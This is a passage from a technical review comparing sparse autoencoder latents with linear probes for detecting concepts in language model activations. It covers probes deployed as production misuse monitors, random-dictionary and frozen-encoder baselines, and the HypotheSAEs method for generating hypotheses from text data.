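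*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested detectors of harassment and violence on a version of GPT-4o, using 2,610 passages labelled by experts and an SAE with about 512,000 latents. The SAE probes took each latent's maximum over the text, and the basic activation probe used the last token. The SAE probes generally did better when the training and test passages were of the same kind.

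The researchers then trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested a shift between single messages and longer conversations. They tried each shift on two categories of content, making four comparisons. In two of these, SAE probes did worse on the shifted data than basic probes that had scored the same on ordinary data. This was clearest for the shift from English to other languages.

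Performance was better when the researchers appended a question about the category to the passage and probed the activation at the end of the question. This method matched or beat the basic probe on shifted data in all four comparisons, but it required running the model again. So more computation can improve a probe's performance on shifted data without an SAE.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The main positive case comes from a commercial product that Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, worked on with the Japanese company Rakuten. It detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The detectors had to work on real messages, in English and Japanese, but for privacy reasons they had to be trained on synthetic ones. They used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which ran alongside the main model.

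Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on web text in both languages, then trained a classifier, the SAE probe, to label each token. On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. Its advantage over the ordinary activation probe was larger on real data than on synthetic data. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

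This result is close to what the argument from shifted data predicted. The baselines included attention probes, and Goodfire could not tune the detectors' training on real messages because it had no access to them at that stage. But the result covers a single task, and the company reporting it had an interest in the outcome. The main measure was recall, which suits a filter that must not miss personal data but depends on the detection threshold as well as on how well the detector ranks examples.

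The probe on raw activations also used XGBoost, whose decision trees split on one coordinate at a time. This may put raw activations at a disadvantage, although Goodfire tried logistic regression and found that XGBoost worked better.

A smaller model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes are still useful because a company can add new ones cheaply without retraining a model. Probes on raw activations also have this advantage over fine-tuning.

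### Probes in production

Shifted data matters most in monitoring, because users keep writing prompts unlike those in any training set. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes now run as production monitors for misuse, mainly because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. The study trained 768 probes on three models and found that, for a fixed prompt, a probe can be trained with one batch size and numerical precision and used with another. These changes therefore matter much less than changes in the text.

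*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes complement language-model classifiers well at detecting misuse for cyberattacks, but that robustness to data unlike the training set remains difficult for both. DeepMind's near-perfect result on harmful intent is therefore not typical of full probes.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.630 for a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, even though the model was the same. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples raised the AUC to 0.753. On another group of tasks, the same change made almost no difference on average (0.779 against 0.783). The mathematics task would be a better test for SAEs than harmful intent, because the standard probe leaves so much room for improvement.

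### Why the results differ

Language coverage is one possible explanation. The "living room" latent was tied to English, while Goodfire included Japanese text in its SAE's training data and found that SAE probes had no advantage on English alone. But Goodfire's classifiers also trained on Japanese examples, so the study didn't test transfer to a new language. The two studies that tested such transfer for harmful content disagree. OpenAI's SAE probes transferred poorly, whereas Anthropic's latents scored 0.96 on translated and encoded prompts, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Transfer may require a multilingual SAE, but the classifier must also select latents that respond to the concept in every language.

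The text used to train the SAE also matters. Smith and colleagues first used SAEs trained on web text formatted as user prompts. Further training on real conversations closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the full probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts made no significant further difference. Heindrich and colleagues used the original SAEs, so their latents may have had the same weakness.

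The number of latents has no consistent effect across the studies. One latent was better than eight for "living room" and entailment, but eight were better for politicians. Fitting the training set for harmful intent took about 20. OpenAI's moderation probes worked best with about 1,000, although ten were competitive for harassment when training data was plentiful. Using fewer latents removes some accidental cues, but it can remove parts of a concept that the SAE splits across several latents.

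Goodfire suspects that its SAE's modest width also helped, because a wider SAE splits each concept among more latents, and a small training set may cover only some of them. Its SAE had eight latents per residual-stream coordinate, compared with about 32 in most earlier work. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width hardly mattered, but they tested this on data similar to the training set. Training SAEs of several widths on the same text and repeating the Rakuten comparison would show whether width matters after a shift.

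## Random dictionaries and other reference points

Guessing gives an AUC or an accuracy of 0.5, and most papers use that score as the baseline for a detector that has learned nothing. This baseline is reasonable for one detector chosen in advance, but too low for a method that searches tens of thousands of latents, because the best of that many random directions can detect a concept fairly well, even on new texts.

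### Why random directions beat guessing

Latents unrelated to the labels fall back to 0.5 on held-out texts, however well the best of them scored in the search. Random directions in activation space can stay above 0.5. If a model's average activation differs between positive and negative texts, almost every direction captures a small part of that difference, which carries over to new texts.

Suppose the mean-difference direction has an AUC of 0.99, and that activations vary equally in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the mean-difference direction then has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09, which gives an AUC of only 0.58. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If they varied in only 100 dimensions, the best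 random direction would have a cosine of about 0.42 and an AUC of about 0.83, without any training.

A better baseline therefore comes from running the same search on a random dictionary with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The study that matched latents of CLIP and DINOv2 to human annotations did this with an untrained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues built a similar test for language models, using SAEs with one part random and the rest trained.

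### Three frozen controls

Each of their controls trains like an ordinary SAE, with one restriction:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.
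- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They drew the random vectors either uniformly from all directions or with a preference for directions in which real activations vary most. The soft-frozen decoder used only uniform vectors, so each ordinary SAE had five controls.

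The table shows accuracy (not AUC) with one latent (k = 1) on SAEBench's older probing test, which covers five kinds of concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. Each figure is an average over three seeds, with its standard deviation, for SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| Model and layer | Design | Trained SAE | Best control | Better frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.638 ± 0.013 |
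| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.702 ± 0.009 | 0.652 ± 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 ± 0.032 | 0.758 ± 0.037 | 0.722 ± 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 ± 0.028 | 0.736 ± 0.042 | 0.701 ± 0.016 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 ± 0.039 | 0.752 ± 0.046 | 0.713 ± 0.010 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 ± 0.034 | 0.768 ± 0.040 | 0.682 ± 0.014 |

Guessing gives a score of 0.5, so it is more useful to compare each score's margin above 0.5. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the best control has a margin of 0.192, which is 87% of the trained SAE's 0.221. For JumpReLU at layer 19, the share is 75%, the lowest in the table. The highest is 99%. The paper reports the BatchTopK gap as 4% of the trained SAE's whole score, which makes the gap look smaller because that score includes the 0.5 that guessing would give.

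Training still helped. The ordinary SAE scored higher than its control in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 21, compared with the one or two expected by chance. One of the 21 hardly counts because the control failed to train and scored exactly 0.500.

Against the best control, however, only one of the six gaps is significant, the one for JumpReLU at layer 19. This isn't good evidence that the controls match trained SAEs in the other five comparisons, because there were only three seeds each. The gap for BatchTopK at layer 12, for example, was 0.029 and would have needed to be about 0.04 to be significant. Picking the best of five controls after seeing the scores also biases the comparison slightly in the controls' favor.

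### How random the controls are

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. An obvious objection is that their controls also learned a good deal. In a detection test, the encoder matters most because it determines when a latent is active. Both decoder controls have a trained encoder, and in every row of the table the best control is one of these two. These results show that good detection doesn't require learned decoder directions, but not that random detectors are nearly as good as learned ones.

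The frozen encoder is a better test of that. It keeps between 61% and 80% of the trained SAEs' accuracy above guessing. I therefore put the floor for this test at roughly 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the model and layer, rather than at 0.5 or at the scores of the best controls. This supports a weaker version of the paper's conclusion. A large dictionary of random detectors can achieve most of the k = 1 score above 0.5, but training the encoder adds a substantial amount.

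The control that scored 0.692 also benefited from its initial directions, which follow the variation in real activations. With directions drawn uniformly instead, the same control scored 0.669 and kept 76%.

The soft-frozen decoder can come much nearer to a given feature than purely random directions can. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The best of 73,728 purely random directions reaches only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the permitted distance of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the control still almost certainly can't match the feature closely.

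Tightening the limit tests how much this freedom matters. For BatchTopK at layer 12, raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered accuracy from 0.659 to 0.637. The fully frozen decoder with uniform directions scored 0.669, higher than either, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

No single control matched this BatchTopK SAE on every test. The frozen decoder that came closest in probing scored much lower at editing facts about cities (0.554, against 0.720 for the trained SAE). The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing (0.728) but did worse at probing. The abstract's statement that the controls "match fully-trained SAEs" is based on the best control from each test.

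### Tests with known features

Artificial data provides a stricter check, because researchers can compare each latent with the true features. When some features were much more common than others, the top-k design recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Korznikov and colleagues also tried an easier version in which all 3,200 features were equally common. The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 features.

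They suggest that a strict limit on the number of active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. The top-k SAE didn't have this advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained version as those of other designs did to theirs.

Top-k SAEs don't always succeed on artificial data either. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) made data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per example. The directions learned by a top-k SAE had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 equally common features in total, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so neither result indicates how well SAEs do on language models.

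Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 of their settings. It has no encoder. For each activation x, it searches for the non-negative code a that minimises

½‖x − D a − c‖² + λ‖a‖₁

It then readjusts the sizes of the active entries without the penalty and updates the dictionary D. Another penalty discourages latents that are active together from having similar directions. ConSDL succeeded on the same data, so the SAEs' failures in these settings must come from how they learn rather than from missing information.

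### SAEs trained on random language models

The frozen controls remove part of what the SAE learns but leave the language model intact. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead. They trained ordinary top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training began. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the original word embeddings.

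Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then use each description to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. They scored these judgements by AUROC, which here measures how well a description predicts when a latent activates, not how well the latent detects a chosen concept. In the larger models, SAEs for random and trained models often had similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

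In a further condition that helps explain the result, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the same word no longer had the same vector. The scores fell close to chance. Latents can therefore be easy to describe simply because each word enters the model as a consistent vector, and a random network can preserve that consistency. If an activation x is a sparse sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives a sparse sum of Wd₁, Wd₂ and so on, and an SAE can still find those directions.

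In random models, a latent's strongest activity tended to fall on one or a few tokens, whereas in the later layers of trained models it spread over more tokens, as one would expect if those latents represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which separated trained from random models better than the description scores did.

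Many concept tests could have the same weakness. A latent that responds to a single word can be a good detector of a two-word phrase or a programming language, and in *AxBench*, simple word counts did almost as well as the best latents. Running a concept test on an SAE for a random model would show how much of the score depends on what the language model has learned. For some subjects, learning makes a large difference. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

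### Random labels as a control for probes

Probes need a different control because they can learn arbitrary labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

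A control for the concept tests in this literature could assign a random label to each possible last token, then give each text the label of its last token. A full probe with thousands of weights could memorise many of these labels, but a single latent is unlikely to separate a random half of the vocabulary from the other half. This control would therefore probably reduce the credit given to full probes more than the credit given to latents. Labelling each text independently at random wouldn't serve the same purpose, because every method would score about 0.5 on the test set with no pattern to carry over.

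Memorising last tokens is a problem in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human ones in a space. Logistic regression on the full activation had picked up a similar cue, and it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on over 2.5 million tokens of other text.

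### Dictionaries built with labels

An upper reference point is as useful as a lower one, and *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) gets one by building a dictionary from labels. It uses a task that GPT-2 small does well, completing a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a book to someone, the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had identified three facts that the model uses: which name appears once, which name is repeated, and which comes first.

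For each possible value of each fact, their dictionary has one direction. For example, the direction for "the answer is Mary" is

u = (average activation when the answer is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

This is the mean-difference direction multiplied by a constant. The edit to change the answer from Mary to John subtracts Mary's direction from the activation and adds John's. It counts as successful if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the activation from a real prompt whose answer is John.

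Because an SAE might divide the task up differently from the labelled dictionary, Makelov and colleagues searched for the one latent to remove and the one to add that brought the activation closest to its target. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, since replacing all of it would succeed without separating the three facts. SAEs with the original ReLU design did much worse than the labelled dictionary. Top-k SAEs trained on prompts from the task came close to it, particularly when the search could use any latent rather than only those that matched the relevant fact.

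Makelov and colleagues also tried an SAE with its decoder frozen at its random starting values, and it did significantly worse. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' results, in which fully frozen decoders also did worse than trained SAEs at editing in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAEs, but it could still change during training, unlike the decoder in Makelov and colleagues' control.

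A labelled dictionary is harder to use as a ceiling for detection, because if the labels determine when each entry is active, every entry detects its concept perfectly by definition. A fair ceiling has to apply the labelled direction to new activations without using their labels, as *AxBench* did with its mean-difference directions. Those directions had an average AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.917 for the latents chosen using labels.

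With a floor of 0.5, those latents cover 94% of the distance to the ceiling. If a random dictionary scored 0.80 on the same test and that score became the floor, they would cover 82%. If it scored 0.88, they would cover only 60%. *AxBench* didn't include a random dictionary, so these two scores are invented, but they show how strongly the assessment of SAEs depends on the floor.

The ceiling also depends on which concepts the researcher chooses. Makelov and colleagues used facts that earlier experiments had tied to the model's computation. They note that the concepts in most detection tests make sense to people but may not correspond to anything the model uses. Finding suitable facts takes considerable work for each task, and all their examples are built from sentence templates.

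### Ranking SAE designs by probing

Researchers also use detection scores to decide which SAE design is best. Gao and colleagues compared designs by the loss of the best one-latent classifier for each of their tasks. If the classifier gives an example a probability p of being positive, and the example's label y is 0 or 1, the loss is the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

AUC only penalises putting examples in the wrong order, but this loss also penalises probabilities that are too confident. On GPT-2 small, top-k SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs.

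SAEBench reports accuracy instead, along with two baselines computed from raw activations. A probe on the full activation serves as a ceiling, and a probe on the k best residual-stream coordinates serves as a floor. The floor is weak for a large SAE because the coordinates are selected from only 2,304 candidates, while the SAE's latents are selected from tens of thousands. A frozen encoder as wide as the SAE would remove that difference.

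Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries. All had about 16,000 latents and used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they chose the sparsity level with the highest average test AUC across the 113 datasets. Probes on 16 latents did slightly better with newer designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

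With eight designs, the correlation between publication date and score would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. Still, a little over a year of work on better SAEs had at most a small effect on this measure.

In a more recent comparison on the same 113 tasks, Choi and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128. The table gives the average AUC with one latent and with five. The last column shows how reproducible each design is on Pythia-160M. For this, they trained each SAE three times, paired up the latents from different runs, and measured the correlation between their values, averaging over nine combinations of width and sparsity.

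| Design | Pythia, k = 1 | Pythia, k = 5 | GPT-2, k = 1 | GPT-2, k = 5 | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Top-k | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| iSAE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
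| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

MP-SAE, which selects its active latents one at a time, scores clearly lower than the other six. Those six are within 0.03 of one another on Pythia and within 0.01 on GPT-2 at k = 1, but they differ greatly in reproducibility. ConSDL and iSAE both score 0.73 on Pythia, although the correlation between runs is 0.77 for one and 0.43 for the other. Two training runs can therefore produce quite different sets of latents that detect these concepts equally well.

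ConSDL recovered artificial features almost perfectly, but this also brought no improvement in probing. Either real activations are too unlike the artificial data, or the probing test is not sensitive to what ConSDL does better. ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train as a top-k SAE of the same size, so someone who only wants detectors for known concepts has little reason to use it.

The designs' scores differed more in vision models, where Choi and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve. With one latent from CLIP, ConSDL scored 0.52, top-k 0.46 and iSAE 0.24. But iSAE's score rose to 0.50 with five latents, and the scoring rule probably explains its poor result with one. Its latents can be negative, so a latent could represent one kind of object with positive values and another with negative ones. When using one latent, the researchers scored images by its absolute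 value, which would treat the two kinds alike. AUC could stay high despite this if both kinds are rare, as it does for a unit that responds to both Korean and citations, but precision would fall sharply.

### Differences between designs and distance from a control

To judge whether a better probing score means a better SAE, it helps to compare the score differences between SAE designs with the gap between each design and its control. Korznikov and colleagues tested two designs and their controls in the same way, so their results allow this comparison.

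| Model and layer | Gap between trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Gap to best control (BatchTopK / JumpReLU) | Gap to better frozen encoder (BatchTopK / JumpReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 0.017 | 0.029 / 0.002 | 0.083 / 0.052 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | 0.007 | 0.048 / 0.077 | 0.084 / 0.112 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 0.032 | 0.014 / 0.030 | 0.053 / 0.116 |

Training the encoder makes more difference than the choice of design in every row. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs are also much further from their best controls than from each other, but on Llama-3-8B, the two designs are slightly further apart than either is from its best control. None of the three gaps between designs is larger than the typical variation between seeds, so this test can't rank the two designs.

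The 113-dataset test can detect smaller differences. Choi and colleagues' scores varied by less than 0.005 between seeds, so top-k's lead of 0.02 over ReLU on Pythia is probably real. Their main probing comparison doesn't include a random dictionary, though, so it doesn't show whether that lead is large. If a control with a frozen encoder scored 0.55 on those tasks, the lead would be small compared with what either design had learned, but if it scored 0.68, top-k's margin over the control would be 0.04, twice ReLU's.

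## Finding concepts nobody has labelled

In nearly every test so far, researchers started with a named concept and labelled examples of it. In discovery, they start with a question, such as why some headlines attract more clicks than others, and look for a concept that answers it. Many SAE researchers now think discovery is the best use of SAEs. Probing scores are a poor measure of how well SAEs do this, so researchers need other tests and baselines.

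### Concepts as inputs and as answers

Peng and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the conflicting results on SAEs. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, so the SAE is compared with methods that can learn directly from labels or instructions. Those methods can't learn a concept until someone names it, so an SAE can do badly at detection and still be valuable for discovery.

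They also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, the researcher can use a language model to mark every headline that expresses surprise, then check whether those headlines got more clicks. This check doesn't use the latent, so a latent that misses half of the surprising headlines could still lead to the right idea, even though it would be a poor detector. The language model would include the headlines the latent missed. Feature absorption and latents tied to one language should therefore be less of a problem for discovery. Researchers can use the check to reject a false hypothesis, but not to find a concept that no latent suggested.

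Given this distinction, the negative results leave open whether SAEs are good at discovery. But SAEs have more competition than the distinction implies, because probes can also help with discovery. Although researchers can't train a probe on an unnamed concept, they can train one on an outcome, such as clicks, and then read the texts that score highest.

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues rely on two main examples of success. In one, Lindsey and colleagues studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet and found that it represented "rabbit" before starting the line that ends with that word. They confirmed this by changing the model's activations. The other is a method for explaining outcomes in text data, which Peng and the same four colleagues developed. This method has been compared with baselines much more than the rabbit finding has.

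### How HypotheSAEs works

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, call their method HypotheSAEs. It takes a collection of texts with an outcome for each and returns a chosen number of short descriptions, such as "asks a question directly to the reader", that should predict the outcome. The method and its test have four steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and train a top-k SAE on the embeddings. The embeddings come from an OpenAI model and have 1,536 coordinates. The SAE has only about a thousand latents, because it needs to cover one collection and not all of language.
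2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the latents, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (a method called the lasso). Adjust the penalty until exactly the desired number of latents, usually 20, have nonzero weights.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a chosen latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this to get three descriptions, and keep the one that best separates 100 more texts of each kind.
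4. Ask GPT-4o mini whether each description applies to each held-out text, and test whether the answers predict the outcome.

Only the second and fourth steps use the outcome, and no step uses labels for concepts.

Movva and colleagues prove a result that connects the latent to its description. Let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1, let Z be 1 when the latent is active, and let Ẑ be 1 when the description applies. They measure how well the latent predicts the outcome by its separation score,

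S(Z) = | E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] |

and define S(Ẑ) in the same way. Then

| S(Ẑ) − S(Z) | ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent's activity. The denominator is close to 1 for rare concepts, so an accurate description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive.

This guarantee is weak for realistic descriptions. If precision and recall were both 0.84, in line with the average F1 of the study's descriptions, the two separation scores could differ by at least 0.16. On the headline data, all but one of the significant descriptions had a separation score of 0.16 or less. A description could therefore lose the latent's whole effect without violating the bound, so the test on held-out texts is essential.

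### Results against other methods

Movva and colleagues first tested the method on about 12,000 Wikipedia articles and 21,000 bills from the US Congress that people had already sorted into detailed topics. They merged the five most common topics in each collection into one positive class and checked whether the method could recover them as five separate hypotheses. They then matched each hypothesis to a topic and computed the F1 between the two sets of labels.

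They then used three real collections:

- pairs of headlines for the same article on the website Upworthy, which had shown readers one or the other at random
- restaurant reviews from Yelp, with one to five stars
- speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress, with the speaker's party

There were three main baselines. BERTopic groups the embeddings into clusters, and a language model names each cluster. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, and a language model describes that network's neurons. HypoGeniC generates hypotheses directly by prompting a language model with labelled examples, then generates new ones from examples that the old ones get wrong.

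For the real collections, the table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses made a significant separate contribution to predicting the outcome on held-out texts, after a correction for testing 20 at once. The last column is the cost of analysing the speeches at January 2025 prices.

| Method | F1, Wikipedia topics | F1, bill topics | Headlines | Yelp | Speeches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
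| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.67 | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, while the best baseline produced 24. Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were both helpful and easy to interpret, compared with seven from BERTopic, the next best method.

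Clustering is a better baseline than these totals suggest. On bills, BERTopic nearly matched HypotheSAEs by F1, and a language model judged BERTopic's hypotheses closer in meaning to the real topics than those from HypotheSAEs (0.88 against 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1). BERTopic did worst on headlines, where the two headlines in each pair are about the same article. Sorting texts by topic probably helps little there, because the paired headlines differ mainly in wording and tone.

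The comparison with direct prompting is less evenly matched. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o mini to propose hypotheses, whereas HypotheSAEs used the larger GPT-4o to describe latents. HypoGeniC and NLParam also trained on at most 20,000 texts, because both use a language model to label every training text for every hypothesis. Movva and colleagues gave the baselines up to 50 times their own method's budget, so the cost advantage is real, but the result doesn't show what a stronger model would find by reading the texts.

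HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, explaining 78% of the variance against 76%. One of its most predictive hypotheses was that a review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which almost restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

The most direct evidence for the SAE comes from an experiment in which Movva and colleagues replaced its latents and kept the rest of the method. They tried the embedding's own coordinates, its 256 main directions of variation, and 20 neurons trained to predict the outcome. The best replacement produced 30 significant hypotheses, compared with 45 for the SAE. The trained neurons were the easiest of the three replacements to describe, but their descriptions had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.84 for latents. This agrees with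 the earlier finding that typical latents are easier to describe than typical neurons. The experiment didn't include a random dictionary with as many latents as the SAE, so we can't tell how many of the 45 hypotheses depend on what the SAE learned.

### What AUC measures in discovery

Movva and colleagues also report AUC, but here it measures how well the language model's yes-or-no answers predict the outcome. On headlines, the individual hypotheses had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. A detector with these scores would be almost useless, but they are respectable for a single explanation of why one headline gets more clicks than another, because many other things also affect clicks.

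A hypothesis can describe a large effect and still have an AUC close to 0.5, so someone who selects hypotheses by AUC alone could discard a good one. The hypothesis about headlines that mention photography or images had the largest separation score, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51, probably because such headlines are rare. Suppose 2% of headlines have some property, and these win 75% of the time while the others win 49.5% of the time. The difference is about 0.26, but the AUC is 0.51 because in most pairs of winning and losing headlines, both lack the property and are tied.

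When a regression combined all 20 hypotheses, the SAE's AUC was 0.69 on headlines and 0.70 on speeches, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 for the best baselines. The SAE's lead was much larger in the number of significant hypotheses, so its main advantage was finding more distinct patterns, and it improved overall prediction only modestly.

A high AUC also doesn't show that a finding is new. To test for novelty, Movva and colleagues compared their hypotheses with earlier research on the same data. An economics study had published 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 stayed significant when the regression controlled for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to understand. For example, the phrase "oil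 companies" marks Democratic speeches, but the corresponding hypothesis includes the detail that the speaker criticises the companies.

Still, 300 phrases from an earlier study are a modest baseline. A lasso that selected from all the words and phrases in the training speeches would have been as unrestricted as the SAE, and would probably have scored higher.

### Finding faults in labelled data

Researchers can use the same approach to find out what a dataset's labels actually correlate with, by looking for latents that predict the label and checking whether the latents' descriptions make sense. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines published during the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Researchers would be unlikely to label that cue in advance, and it suggests that the headlines differ in some way unrelated to politics. In their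 study of classifiers for harmful prompts, Bricken and colleagues also used latents to find an irrelevant formatting cue in synthetic training data.

Two of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases, discussed earlier as classification results, began as discoveries of this kind. Latents led them to the doubtful grammar labels in CoLA and to the difference in final punctuation between human and ChatGPT texts. They later found that ordinary logistic regression could have revealed both faults. Most of the CoLA sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the probe classified as ungrammatical really were ungrammatical, and the probe for ChatGPT's writing visibly responded to punctuation. The single latent scored better on the mislabelled CoLA sentences, but that matters little here because either method was enough to cast doubt on the labels.

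Kantamneni and colleagues think SAEs keep two advantages over probes. The first is convenience, since websites such as Neuronpedia already describe many latents, while a new probe has to be run over a corpus before anyone can interpret it. The second is that an SAE can separate cues that a probe can mix into a single direction. In the punctuation case one cue dominated, so the probe was easy to interpret. A dataset with five weaker faults would test the second advantage properly.

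### Two lessons from strong baselines

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post about its SAE experiments, Marks grouped the punctuation result with two other cases where a simple method did well on a task that had seemed to favour interpretability. In one, an exercise in auditing a language model, searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative. In the other, the gender cue mentioned earlier, deleting gendered words did well.

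Marks draws two lessons from such cases. One is that the SAE's original success was less impressive than it looked, so it is weaker evidence that SAEs in particular are useful. The other is that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than people thought, which makes the whole field less important. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. He thinks semantic search supports almost only the second, because it doesn't use the model's internals. A probe that someone inspects to find a spurious cue is arguably an interpretability method itself, so its success mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another interpretability technique.

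One respondent compared SAEs to clustering, which can make partial sense of activations but probably won't find a model's true features. The respondent thought SAEs could still suggest useful hypotheses, but was unsure whether they did so better than methods that need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training beforehand. Marks accepted the comparison but attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He expects more value from cases where people know what they want to remove but can't collect data that isolates it. The respondent doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

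### Language models as readers

Two studies have since compared SAEs directly with language models that read the data, and they reach different conclusions.

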